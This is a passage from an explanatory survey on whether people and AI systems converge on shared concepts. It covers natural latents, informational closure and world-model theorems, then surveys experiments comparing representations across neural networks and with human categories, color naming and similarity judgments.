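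The exact bias explains everything the batches share, but neither batch fully reveals it. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates how much someone who has seen one long batch could still learn about the bias from another of the same length. The second batch doubles the sample and halves the variance of the estimate, which provides about half a bit of information. This amount doesn't shrink as the batches get longer, because a second batch of equal length always doubles the sample.

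The same work calculates the smallest possible errors for two jointly normal measurements. Measurements with a correlation of 0.99 share about 2.8 bits of information, and the best compromise between mediation and redundancy errors leaves about 0.2 bits of each. At a correlation of 0.5, they share only about 0.21 bits, and each error is about 0.085 bits, or two-fifths of the shared information. People and AI systems with very similar evidence could therefore share detailed concepts almost perfectly, but if their evidence barely overlapped, they might have no shared variable worth naming.

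### When one observer is far more capable

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. A physicist and a much more capable AI system could meet this condition for a gas whose molecules neither can track. But a more capable observer will often predict better. If Bob films each coin toss with a high-speed camera and calculates how the coin will land, he can predict every toss without using the coin's bias. His probabilities then differ from Alice's, so the theorem does not guarantee that he has the concept.

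Concepts can also differ greatly when predictions seem close. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives the example of a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, the amount of evidence needed to persuade either of them of the other's view. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he sees no relationship between input and output.

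Readers who replied questioned whether this example shows a defect. They argued that a small amount of evidence should sometimes change concepts a great deal, as when a short report of a decisive experiment rightly changes how scientists think about the brain. They also suggested that realistic observers would keep both hypotheses, each with its own concepts. Alice and Bob could then understand each other and disagree only about which description fits the channel.

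There is also a partial mathematical repair, which replaces each natural latent with a more complicated one so that Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. A later proof extends the repair to other cases, but its bound weakens as the number of variables increases. A 2025 comment in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* still acknowledged that the theorem is not robust when predictions agree only approximately. The replies are most convincing when both observers have already considered the same hypotheses, and less reassuring about an AI system whose better predictions come from a hypothesis no person has thought of.

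Alice and Bob must also divide the data in the same way. Suppose Alice divides the photograph of the bicycle into patches and Bob divides it into red, green and blue light. Alice can tell the frame's color from any patch of it, but Bob can't tell it from any one kind of light, although each shows the bicycle's shape. The size of the parts matters even when observers divide the data in similar ways. An observer learns very little about a die's bias from a single roll but a lot from 500.

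The theorem also sets no limits on computation, so it holds even if Bob's variable is an encrypted version of Alice's and nobody has the key. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that when translation is possible in principle, observers still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

Many things that people care about may not be natural latents. According to the 2025 discussion, ordinary sensors often fail to determine them, even approximately. For example, neither Ella's behavior in the morning nor her behavior in the afternoon may be enough to tell whether she intends to kill herself. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* accepts that faithful translation between two ontologies might be impossible, but treats this as unlikely for neural networks.

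### Several concepts at once

Observers usually explain data with many concepts together. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation concerns how to organize a whole description of the world into parts. *Research directions in condensation* explains that two descriptions should match variable for variable if they satisfy strict conditions. Under weaker conditions, a small set of variables in one description determines each variable in the other.

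A random walk illustrates the weaker kind of match. Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly, stepping up for heads and down for tails. One observer summarizes the path by recording the walker's position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another starts with the position a third of the way through and divides the rest at different points as well. Both summaries capture how different stretches of the path are related. Their entries don't match, but a few entries from one are enough to estimate an entry in the other with reasonable confidence. If human and AI concepts were related like this, people could express an AI system's concept with a short phrase even if they had no word for it.

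### Levels that predict themselves

Another way to look for shared patterns is to ask which levels of description can stand on their own. Programmers can predict and change what software does without knowing about individual electrons in the computer. *Software in the natural world* (2024) uses this as a model for higher-level processes in nature. Its test of informational closure compares a detailed description X with a higher-level description Z calculated from it. Z is closed if

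I(future of Z; past of X | past of Z) = 0.

If a description Z is closed, someone who knows its history can't predict its future any better by learning the details it leaves out. A description of a Game of Life grid in terms of gliders and eaters is closed only if it includes all debris that could wreck them. The number of cells that are on is usually not closed, because grids with the same history of totals can have different totals later.

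Franklin and Robertson's screening-off test is similar in form to informational closure, but someone has to choose what to predict. Informational closure always concerns the level's own future, so its definition doesn't refer to anyone's interests. *Software in the natural world* also defines causal closure, which concerns whether someone can control a level without knowing the details beneath it. Computational closure concerns whether a level independently runs part of the whole system's computation, and its definition uses Shalizi and Crutchfield's work on causal states. According to the review *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science* (2025), informational and causal closure are equivalent, and both are stricter than computational closure.

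A system can have many informationally closed levels. The fully detailed description is always closed, and so is a useless one that puts every possible state into one group. If twenty lamps flicker independently, any selection of them forms a closed level, which gives about a million levels. Even a description of the trout-turkey can be closed, if the trout's movements and the turkey's movements each form a closed level and the animals move independently.

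*Software in the natural world* reduces this abundance by counting only computationally distinct processes, which it represents as nested machines. Several levels can still remain, and observers with different interests can use different ones. The test also still requires a noise tolerance, because closure is rarely exact outside mathematics. For example, an overheated chip can crash a program.

Observers with different aims can all check whether a level is closed. If it is far from closed, anyone who wants to predict it has a reason to look at the details beneath it. If it is closed, those details won't improve anyone's predictions of it, though they might make the calculation faster. An observer who has the details may still have no interest in predicting that level.

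### What agents with many goals must know

Other theorems start from an agent's success rather than from the structure of its data. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and gives an algorithm for recovering that model.

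An agent's choices can reveal what it has learned. Suppose each press of a faulty light switch has a 30 percent chance of turning on a lamp. Before pressing the switch 100 times, the agent chooses whether to aim for the lamp to come on at most k times or more than k times. A capable agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice changes when k is around 30. By trying different values of k, an outsider can find the agent's estimate of the probability to within about one percentage point. An agent that pursued only one goal might never need such an estimate.

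Richens and colleagues conclude that any truly general AI system must learn a world model. Because the system's internal activity must encode this model, they think the theorem also supports attempts to find world models inside neural networks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this work to settings where agents see only part of their situation and chance plays a role.

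Two agents that are both good at a wide enough range of goals in the same environment must therefore agree approximately on how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, even if one is a person and the other a machine with a very different design. That is a lot of shared structure, but the theorem takes the states as given and doesn't determine how either agent groups them.

A wider range of goals can even make shared higher-level concepts less necessary. An agent prepared for any reward in the four-state room has to keep all four states separate. Even if we know that an agent has learned the basic rule of its environment, we can't infer which higher-level concepts it will add. Two agents could know the rule for cells in the Game of Life perfectly while one used gliders and the other grouped the cells in a way no person has considered. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist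 Agents* (2026) notes that models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

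## Experiments on whether neural networks converge on the same representations

The theorems about shared patterns hold only under certain conditions, and it takes experiments to find out how closely real systems meet them. Researchers can give the same inputs to separately trained neural networks and measure how similarly the networks represent them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) predicted in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different data and training goals are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and larger networks supposedly recover more of the reality behind them.

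If this is right, observers become more alike as they become more capable, and they disagree about patterns mostly because they still have more to learn. Otherwise, two very capable systems could keep picking out different patterns indefinitely.

A network's representation of an input is a list of numbers. Two networks may use lists of different lengths, so researchers rarely compare the numbers directly. Instead, they compare which inputs have similar representations in each network, and call the degree of agreement representational alignment.

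### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is that networks now learn more tasks, and fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few. The room with the lamp is a simple case, since an agent that has to predict both rewards separately needs all four states. The second is capacity. If there is a best representation for a training goal, large networks are more likely to get close to it, while small ones end up with different approximations. The third is a bias toward simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but deep networks tend to find simple fits, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

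All three arguments allow exceptions. The argument from tasks requires networks to have many tasks in common, and Huh and colleagues accept that a program for predicting protein structures may share little with one that keeps a car in its lane. The argument from capacity assumes that a single best representation exists. The argument from simplicity must take computing power into account, because the simplest usable description can depend on it, as it did for the networks predicting rule 54.

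Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence would happen in an idealized world. This world is a sequence of separate events, and each kind of observation, such as a photograph or a sentence, gives every event its own distinct record. A network learns to tell records of events that happened close together from records picked at random. With enough data and capacity, the similarity between its codes for records a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

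PMI(a,b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

This quantity, pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If two events each occur 10 percent of the time and coincide 4 percent of the time, they coincide four times as often as chance predicts, and the base-2 logarithm of four gives 2 bits. The value is the same whether a network learns from images of the events or from text about them, so both kinds of network learn the same similarities.

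Real photographs and captions don't match one to one. Thousands of different photographs fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and Huh and colleagues doubt that any image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that representations of two kinds of input can agree only to the extent that the inputs share information, but they leave open whether this limit matters in practice.

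### Counting shared neighbors

To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues use mutual nearest neighbors. For each item, they list the k items with the most similar codes in network X, make the same list for network Y, and count the items on both lists:

score = (1/n) × Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

Here n is the number of items, N_X(i) is the list for item i in network X, and the sum covers all items. A score of 1 means the lists match for every item.

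Suppose X processes photographs, Y processes their captions, and k is 3. A tennis ball's nearest neighbors are a lemon, a lime and a baseball in X, and a racket, a net and a baseball in Y, so X and Y share one neighbor out of three. A lemon's nearest neighbors are a lime, a banana and the tennis ball in X, and a lime, a banana and an orange in Y, so they share two. The average overlap for these two items is 0.5. X groups things by how they look and Y by how people use them, and both groupings are real patterns.

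Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that solved more of a standard set of tasks had representations more similar to one another. They also compared language models with vision networks, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and counting how many of each item's ten nearest neighbors (k = 10) were the same in both networks. Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of the vision networks, although the language models had not been trained on pictures. The highest score was only 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbors out of ten, but this is well above the 0.1 out of ten expected for two unrelated networks. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference.

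### How large networks inflate the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two features of large networks can raise similarity scores even when the networks have nothing in common.

One is width, the number of values in each code. Unrelated quantities usually show some accidental correlation in small samples, and wider codes contain more quantities that can correlate. This affects global measures, which use every pair of items. A common one, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks' tables of similarities on a scale from 0 to 1. For unrelated networks, its expected value grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of items, until it levels off. If both networks produced random numbers, the score would be about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, codes of 100 numbers would score about 0.09,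 and codes of 8,192 numbers about 0.89. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbors is k/(n − 1) at any width, where k is the number of neighbors counted for each item.

The other feature is depth. Each layer of a network produces a different representation, and nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks will match, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers give 2,304. If the scores are due to chance, the highest will usually be higher in the larger set. Since more capable networks tend to be both wider and deeper, these effects can look like convergence.

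Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a method they call null calibration. They shuffle the captions so that each picture has the wrong one, and calculate the score again. They apply the same shuffle to every layer and take the highest result, so the correction also covers the search. Repeating this many times gives a threshold t that shuffled data exceed only about 5 percent of the time. The corrected score is

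(s − t) / (1 − t),

where s is the original score, and anything below the threshold counts as zero. An original score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using Huh and colleagues' pictures and captions. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For mutual nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to very short distances showed no agreement after correction. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbors, but not on how far apart those neighbors are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

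The correction can remove evidence for global convergence, but it can't prove that the networks don't converge globally. Gröger and colleagues also say that similarity between representations has no natural scale. We can therefore be more confident that the networks share something than about how much they share.

### Convergence depends on the tolerance

Mutual nearest neighbors compares small neighborhoods and ignores exact distances, while CKA compares the whole collection and uses exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested these two differences separately.

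For a global measure that ignores exact distances, You and colleagues used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The score is the fraction of the n − 1 links in a tree of n items that two networks' trees share. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models agreed more than chance would explain, and larger models generally agreed more. They conclude that convergence on which items are related extends beyond local neighborhoods.

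This is weaker evidence about global structure than it seems. The tree always includes the link from each item to its single nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The tree therefore partly measures neighborhoods again, which helps explain why the two scores correlated at 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared neighbor or link when the networks disagreed about its length. The credit is

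w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the two networks, each divided by a typical large distance in its own network. The number τ sets the tolerance. With a large τ, a shared link earns almost full credit whatever its length in each network. With a small τ, it earns credit only if the lengths nearly match. The table shows how much of the original agreement remains on average.

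| Tolerance τ | Credit when distances differ by 10 percent | Agreement left, neighbors | Agreement left, spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.007% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The figures are roughly what we would expect if the networks' distances for a shared pair typically differed by 15 to 20 percent. Agreement was bound to fall somewhat, because a smaller τ reduces the credit for any mismatch. The weakening of the trend with capability is more informative. Larger models agreed clearly more than smaller ones when the measure ignored distances, but this advantage shrank as the tolerance became stricter. The same happened with videos and text, and with a different measure of distance.

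Whether networks are converging therefore depends on how closely their representations must agree to count as converging. Someone describing Dennett's frames also chooses how much noise to tolerate, but here the tolerance applies to a comparison between two observers. A person searching for pictures that match a caption may only need the networks to agree on which items are neighbors, while an engineer moving a finely tuned safety check from one network to another may also need the distances to match.

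### Neighborhoods of different sizes

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models, from older ones such as GPT-2 to more recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They found the weakest agreement among close neighbors, which seems at first to contradict Gröger and colleagues.

Their method ranks pairs of sentences by how different the sentences' representations are in each model, then calculates the correlation between two models' rankings. It can include every pair or only pairs in which one sentence is among the other's nearest neighbors. On ordinary web text, the correlation was about 0.53 for all pairs. It was about 0.31 when nearest neighbors were defined as the closest 20 percent of sentences, and near 0.10 when they were defined as the closest half a percent.

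Part of this drop may be due to the method. Pairs of close neighbors differ less in distance than pairs from the whole collection, so a disagreement of the same size lowers the correlation more. But the method doesn't always give lower local scores. In a simulated example where two models arranged the items within each small group identically but the groups themselves differently, it gave a perfect local score and a low global one.

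The two results are compatible because Wu and Khosla compare small and large neighborhoods within the same pair of models, while Gröger and colleagues ask which kind of agreement increases as models become more capable. Agreement among close neighbors could be the only kind that grows and still be weaker than overall agreement, for example if it rose from 0.05 to 0.15 as models improved while overall agreement stayed at 0.5.

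Wu and Khosla also tested what the agreement consists of. They gave one model the original sentences and the other model altered ones. Changes such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle" reduced the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" made almost no difference. The models seem to agree on sentences like these mainly because the sentences contain the same words. The correlation can therefore be high even when the sentences differ in a way that matters a great deal to a reader who wants to know who advised whom.

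### Larger collections and better captions

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the local agreement Gröger and colleagues found is coarse. Ten neighbors are about 1 percent of a collection of 1,024 items, and a collection that small may have no other picture very similar to a given picture of a car. Two networks can then choose the same neighbors because there are no better candidates.

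When the collection grew to 15 million items, the average agreement between vision networks and language models on an item's ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a picture of a car, the vision network's neighbors could now be cars in the same pose, while the language model's could be captions about the same make. Pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection alone didn't cause the drop. When Koepke and colleagues kept each neighborhood at 1 percent of the collection as it grew, agreement between vision and language stayed stable.

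With a million items, more capable language models no longer agreed more with vision models when k was 10, but they did when k was 10,000. On this evidence, vision and language models are converging on broad categories such as cars and dogs, but not on how to arrange the members of each category.

Missing information explains only part of the difference. Koepke and colleagues tested increasingly long picture descriptions, up to 500-word ones generated by Google's Gemini. Agreement between vision and language networks rose at first but leveled off between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares the complete order of distances, this agreement reached only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between vision networks. Yet six language models agreed almost perfectly with one another on the fine ordering within categories, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

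Those correlations are much higher than Wu and Khosla's 0.53. The models and texts differed, and Wu and Khosla included older models with different training goals. They also took their main measurements at the second-to-last layer, which may not be where models agree most. A score for "language models" in general therefore means little unless the models, texts and layers are specified.

Koepke and colleagues also reported that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this change to poor captions. Across 21 language models, scores on a general-knowledge test correlated at 0.46 with agreement on the noisy Wikipedia captions, but at 0.66 with agreement on careful descriptions written by people. Shortening those descriptions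 to a tenth of their length reduced the correlation only to 0.59, so clarity seems to matter more than length. Scores on a mathematics test showed no significant relationship with agreement.

This restores the trend for one kind of capability, but only at a coarse scale, since Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbors among 1,024 items. With good captions, vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. About 100 dimensions captured most of what the models shared, while the language models' codes had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions.

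Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear conversion fully matches existing vision representations to language ones. They attribute the remaining gap to the data, so they expect it to persist even in larger networks. They also found that systems built from better-matched vision and language components made fewer of the errors they studied. An approximate conversion can still be useful. Huh and colleagues cite a case in which a single linear layer connected a vision network to a language model well enough for the pair to answer questions about pictures.

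### Networks that predict what happens next

Pictures and captions are static, but an observer that acts has to predict change. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied world models, which are networks that predict the next state of an environment from past states and actions. Each model had a fixed vision network that turned images into codes and a predictor that learned how those codes would change. The predictors had the same design but received codes from different vision networks. They learned five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze, pushing an object and moving a rope.

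Li and colleagues used the predictor that performed best overall as a reference and measured how many nearest neighbors the others shared with it. Over ten passes through the training data, predictors attached to two quite different vision networks, MAE and SigLIP, became more similar to the reference in most tasks. The predictor attached to ResNet, an older vision network design, remained dissimilar to it.

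To check whether the predictors agreed only because their vision networks already did, the researchers measured agreement before the predictor, early in its training and after ten passes. Agreement usually fell at first and then often recovered. In several cases, the predictors became less like their own vision networks, so learning the same changes seems to have created some new agreement. The researchers also joined parts of different predictors through small trained adapters, and several combinations could still plan well.

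This is encouraging for the hypothesis, because a shared task made different observers more alike. But the predictors had the same design and were trained on the same recordings, and agreement did not rise steadily with longer training. ResNet's model was much worse at pushing objects, so its representation may have differed there because it lacked skill. In the maze, though, it succeeded 76 percent of the time, slightly more often than three models in the reference's own family, and still had the least similar representation. As with the robot arms that sorted scenes by room or by gripper position, models could do equally well with different groupings.

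### Whether agreement is agreement about reality

Some philosophers accept the measurements but reject the conclusion about reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, rely on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a system sees a dog or a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, in which case its response to the horse is an error, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light", and then there is no error. Finding the same state in a second network doesn't show which of these it represents, because the second network could respond to dogs and badly lit horses in the same way.

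Landau and Keren think researchers need to find out what a state does for the system, for example which later steps use it and whether the system succeeds when they use it. This objection limits what similarity scores can establish about meaning. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the networks share a real pattern, because a regularity can shorten a description of the data whatever the networks' internal states represent.

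*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects instead that Huh and colleagues define the underlying reality as a probability distribution over events. A distribution isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it in the way they converge on one another. Huh and colleagues have a partial answer, because their proof identifies a particular representation of that distribution, the table of pointwise mutual information. But the proof assumes one-to-one observations, and the experiments with captions suggest that this assumption fails in important ways.

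Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. An animal's Umwelt is the part of the world it can sense and has reason to care about. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't, but don't see red. Bosch and colleagues argue that systems form similar representations to the extent that their senses, data, goals and resources overlap. Neither a network trained to recognize dog breeds nor one trained to detect tumors has the better model of the world.

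If every network is approaching one best representation, the remaining differences between networks should look like random errors, and more capable networks should have fewer of them. If networks instead adapt to different circumstances, their differences should be systematic and should persist. Koepke and colleagues' results favor the second explanation for the details within categories, because vision networks represent those details similarly to one another, as do language models, but the two groups represent them differently. The similarity in broad categories fits either explanation. Those categories may be the best way for almost any observer to divide up the world, or they may only reflect what these networks have in common.

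### Shared data and similar designs

These networks all learned from material shaped by people, who wrote the text, took most of the photographs, chose what to photograph and described it in the captions. Two networks could both treat dogs and wolves as similar because the animals are alike, or because people photograph and describe them in similar ways. Shuffling the captions can't separate these explanations because it destroys both kinds of connection. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also influence the networks, because they often try to build systems that reason like people and favor designs that suit the available computer chips.

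Similar designs can also produce agreement before any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reported an average CKA of 0.864 for untrained networks, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Width can inflate CKA, so the exact values deserve caution, but they show that high similarity needn't come from learning about the world. Wu and Khosla's models also had a correlation of 0.31 on lists of made-up words, which describe nothing. Shared design is less likely to explain the agreement between vision and language models, because shuffling the captions removes most of that agreement without changing the designs.

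The experiments also provide little direct evidence about systems far more capable than people. Researchers need access to a network's internal activity, so they mostly study models whose developers have published the weights, and many of these are much less capable than the best systems of late 2026. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that networks may share representations that people can't interpret, so further convergence wouldn't guarantee that people could understand what the networks share.

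A better test would compare networks with different designs that learned from measurements people had neither selected nor described, such as continuous readings from many kinds of sensor. If these networks still formed the same categories, the agreement would be more likely to come from the world. As AI systems learn more from their own experience, they should keep categories that came from the world but might gradually lose those that came from human text and photographs.

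## Experiments comparing the concepts of models and people

Two networks can agree with each other but not with people, so researchers also compare models with people directly. These comparisons can measure different kinds of agreement. A person and a model might draw the same boundary around a category, counting the same animals as birds, but disagree about its internal structure, such as whether a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin. They might also agree on both but use the category differently, for instance by making different inferences about an unfamiliar animal after learning that it is a bird. Researchers often treat one kind of agreement as evidence of the others.

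### Color words as compression

English has eleven basic color words, and some languages have far fewer. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such differences come mainly from how much precision speakers want. It used the names that speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialized societies gave to 330 color chips, and similar data from American English.

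They modeled color naming as a game. A speaker has a color in mind and says a word, which a listener uses to estimate the color. The color in the speaker's mind is slightly blurred because people can't easily tell very similar shades apart. A vocabulary is complex if its words carry many bits about what the speaker had in mind, and accurate if the listener's estimates are close. The information bottleneck method gives the best possible vocabulary for each weight that speakers might put on accuracy relative to simplicity.

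Every language came close to this limit. The languages fell short of it by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measures complexity by counting color words. Zaslavsky and colleagues also compared each real vocabulary with the matching optimal one, on a scale where 0 means the two are identical. The average difference was 0.18 under their theory and 0.47 under the earlier one. They calculated these averages for languages they had left out when estimating how often people need to mention each color.

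Speakers with the same color vision can therefore have different but equally efficient color vocabularies because they accept different amounts of imprecision. This efficiency is relative to human vision, since the researchers measured closeness on a map of colors in which distances reflect how different two colors look to people. A bee would need a different map, and human color words might be far from optimal on it.

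Human biology does not seem to be necessary for efficient naming. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a color-discrimination game. The networks developed vocabularies that balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do, but only when they had to communicate in separate symbols, as people do with words.

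### Language models naming the same colors

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, gave the 330 colors to 39 models, either as numbers or as images, and asked the models to choose among English color words. Many matched English speakers' color naming poorly, despite training on an enormous amount of English text. Larger models and those with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) usually came closer. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came very close, but an instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters did not. Two other models divided up the colors in ways that resembled surveyed languages with very little written text. A model's color vocabulary can therefore suit some human community but differ from that of its users.

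A second experiment tested how models group colors when they can't rely on English names. Imel and Zaslavsky labeled colors at random with invented words and showed a model some examples. The model then labeled all 330 colors, and a sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. When people did this in an earlier experiment, the random labels gradually turned into orderly categories like those of real languages. The models' labels also became more efficient, but only Gemini 2.0 reproduced people's range of vocabularies, from simple to complex. The other models settled on simple ones.

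Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models share a human bias toward efficient categories and don't merely imitate their training data. The invented words rule out copying English names, but a model could still have learned from human writing which colors people consider similar, which would help it form humanlike groups under any labels. The networks that learned by playing a game are better evidence that such categories can arise without human examples.

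Models and people can also agree about typical colors but differ in other ways. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models that process images and text agreed well with people on typical reds or greens but much less on other shades. The models together used 21 common color terms, and they sometimes named the same color differently depending on the object it was on. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested 162 models on the colors that people associate with 100 words. The spread of the models' uncertainty over the colors differed systematically from the spread of people's answers.

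### Category boundaries and typical members

To test a wider range of categories, Shani and colleagues used people's judgments about 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, furniture and clothing, from three classic psychology studies from the 1970s. For each of more than 40 language models, they sorted the model's codes for the items into as many groups as people had used, then compared the model's groups with people's. Their main score, adjusted mutual information, is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

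Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the codes that enter a model and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or exceeded models a hundred times larger. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, earlier methods that give each word one fixed code, did about as well as many modern models. A system can apparently learn much of where people draw these boundaries from which words occur together, so humanlike boundaries don't show that a model is highly capable.

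The models matched people's judgments much less closely on which members of a category are typical. Shani and colleagues measured how close a model's code for each item, such as "robin", was to its code for the category, such as "bird", and checked whether the closest items were the ones people considered most typical. For most models the correlation was below 0.2, although BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated categories best were usually worse at capturing typicality. These results concern distances between codes, so a model whose codes for "penguin" and "bird" are close together might still answer correctly that a penguin is an unusual bird.

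Shani and colleagues also concluded that models compress more efficiently than people do but lose finer meanings that people keep. Their measure adds the number of bits a grouping carries about individual items to the spread of the items in each group. This spread is the average squared distance from the group's center, measured in the model's own codes. The researchers formed the models' groups with k-means, a standard procedure that tries to minimize this same spread.

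The comparison therefore favors the models by construction. Suppose a model's codes place four items at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. K-means groups 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, for a spread of 0.25. If people group 0 with 10 and 1 with 11, the spread is 25. Both groupings carry one bit, so the human grouping has a far worse total, however useful it is to people. In real data, a difference in bit count could partly offset the difference in spread.

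The results show that human categories are not the tightest clusters in the models' codes, but not that people compress less efficiently or trade efficiency for flexibility. The study of color words also measured closeness in a space specific to one side, that of human vision, but the languages' color categories could have scored poorly because no one had formed them by minimizing distances in that space. A fairer comparison of everyday categories would test how well an item's group predicts an outside variable, such as whether the item can fly or float.

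### What makes similarity judgments humanlike

Researchers can ask a model which objects are more similar instead of measuring distances inside it. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) did this with 77 models and 128 objects, including a lion, a banjo and a car. The human data came from an earlier project in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among three objects. Each model answered 35,000 questions of a slightly different form, such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or to a car. The researchers turned each set of answers into a map in which similar objects are close together, then rotated and rescaled each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible.

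Larger models generally had more humanlike maps, with a correlation of 0.45. But the number of parameters made no distinct contribution once the researchers accounted for other features. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor, followed by the width of a model's internal codes and the length of text it can process. Training on images as well as text predicted a slightly worse fit, though the study included few such models. The results were similar for 213 emotion words.

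Instruction tuning may have helped for two reasons. Studdiford and colleagues think it brings a model's concepts closer to people's, and they found that it made objects from the same category cluster more tightly. It also makes models better at answering questions, and a model that misunderstood the task would give erratic answers and produce a poor map whatever its concepts were like. Better instruction following could explain part of the effect, since scores on a test of it had a correlation of 0.68 with humanlike similarity.

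A model's scores on other tests only partly predicted how humanlike its judgments were. The correlation was 0.74 for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied, difficult tasks, but only 0.36 for a test of reasoning through long stories. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, yet several much weaker open models had more humanlike maps, although one model can't establish a trend. FastText, a simple method that gives each word a fixed code, also did surprisingly well.

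### Living things, feelings and figures of speech

The maps also agreed less with people on animals and food than on furniture and containers. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) found a related weakness by a different method. Twenty people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions such as space, time, causality, emotion and animacy (how closely a word relates to living things).

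The words came from eight stories that one person told while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields from their brain activity. Another 22 people listened to the stories in the scanner. The researchers tested whether the ratings helped explain how the listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's, beyond what the sound of the speech could explain. Ratings from people and from models both helped, to a similar extent overall. The strength of this effect on different dimensions also helped predict how well each listener understood the stories.

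This overall similarity hid differences in how the dimensions were related. Larger models came closer to people, but the gaps remained widest for animacy, emotion and socialness. Hong and colleagues suggest that text captures these dimensions incompletely because people learn them through their bodies and relationships. The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, since the study didn't vary the models' experience. The study also can't show whether the gaps will last, because it tested only five models, all well behind the best systems of late 2026. If the gaps persist, they will affect words people need to tell an AI system whom to protect and what would distress them.

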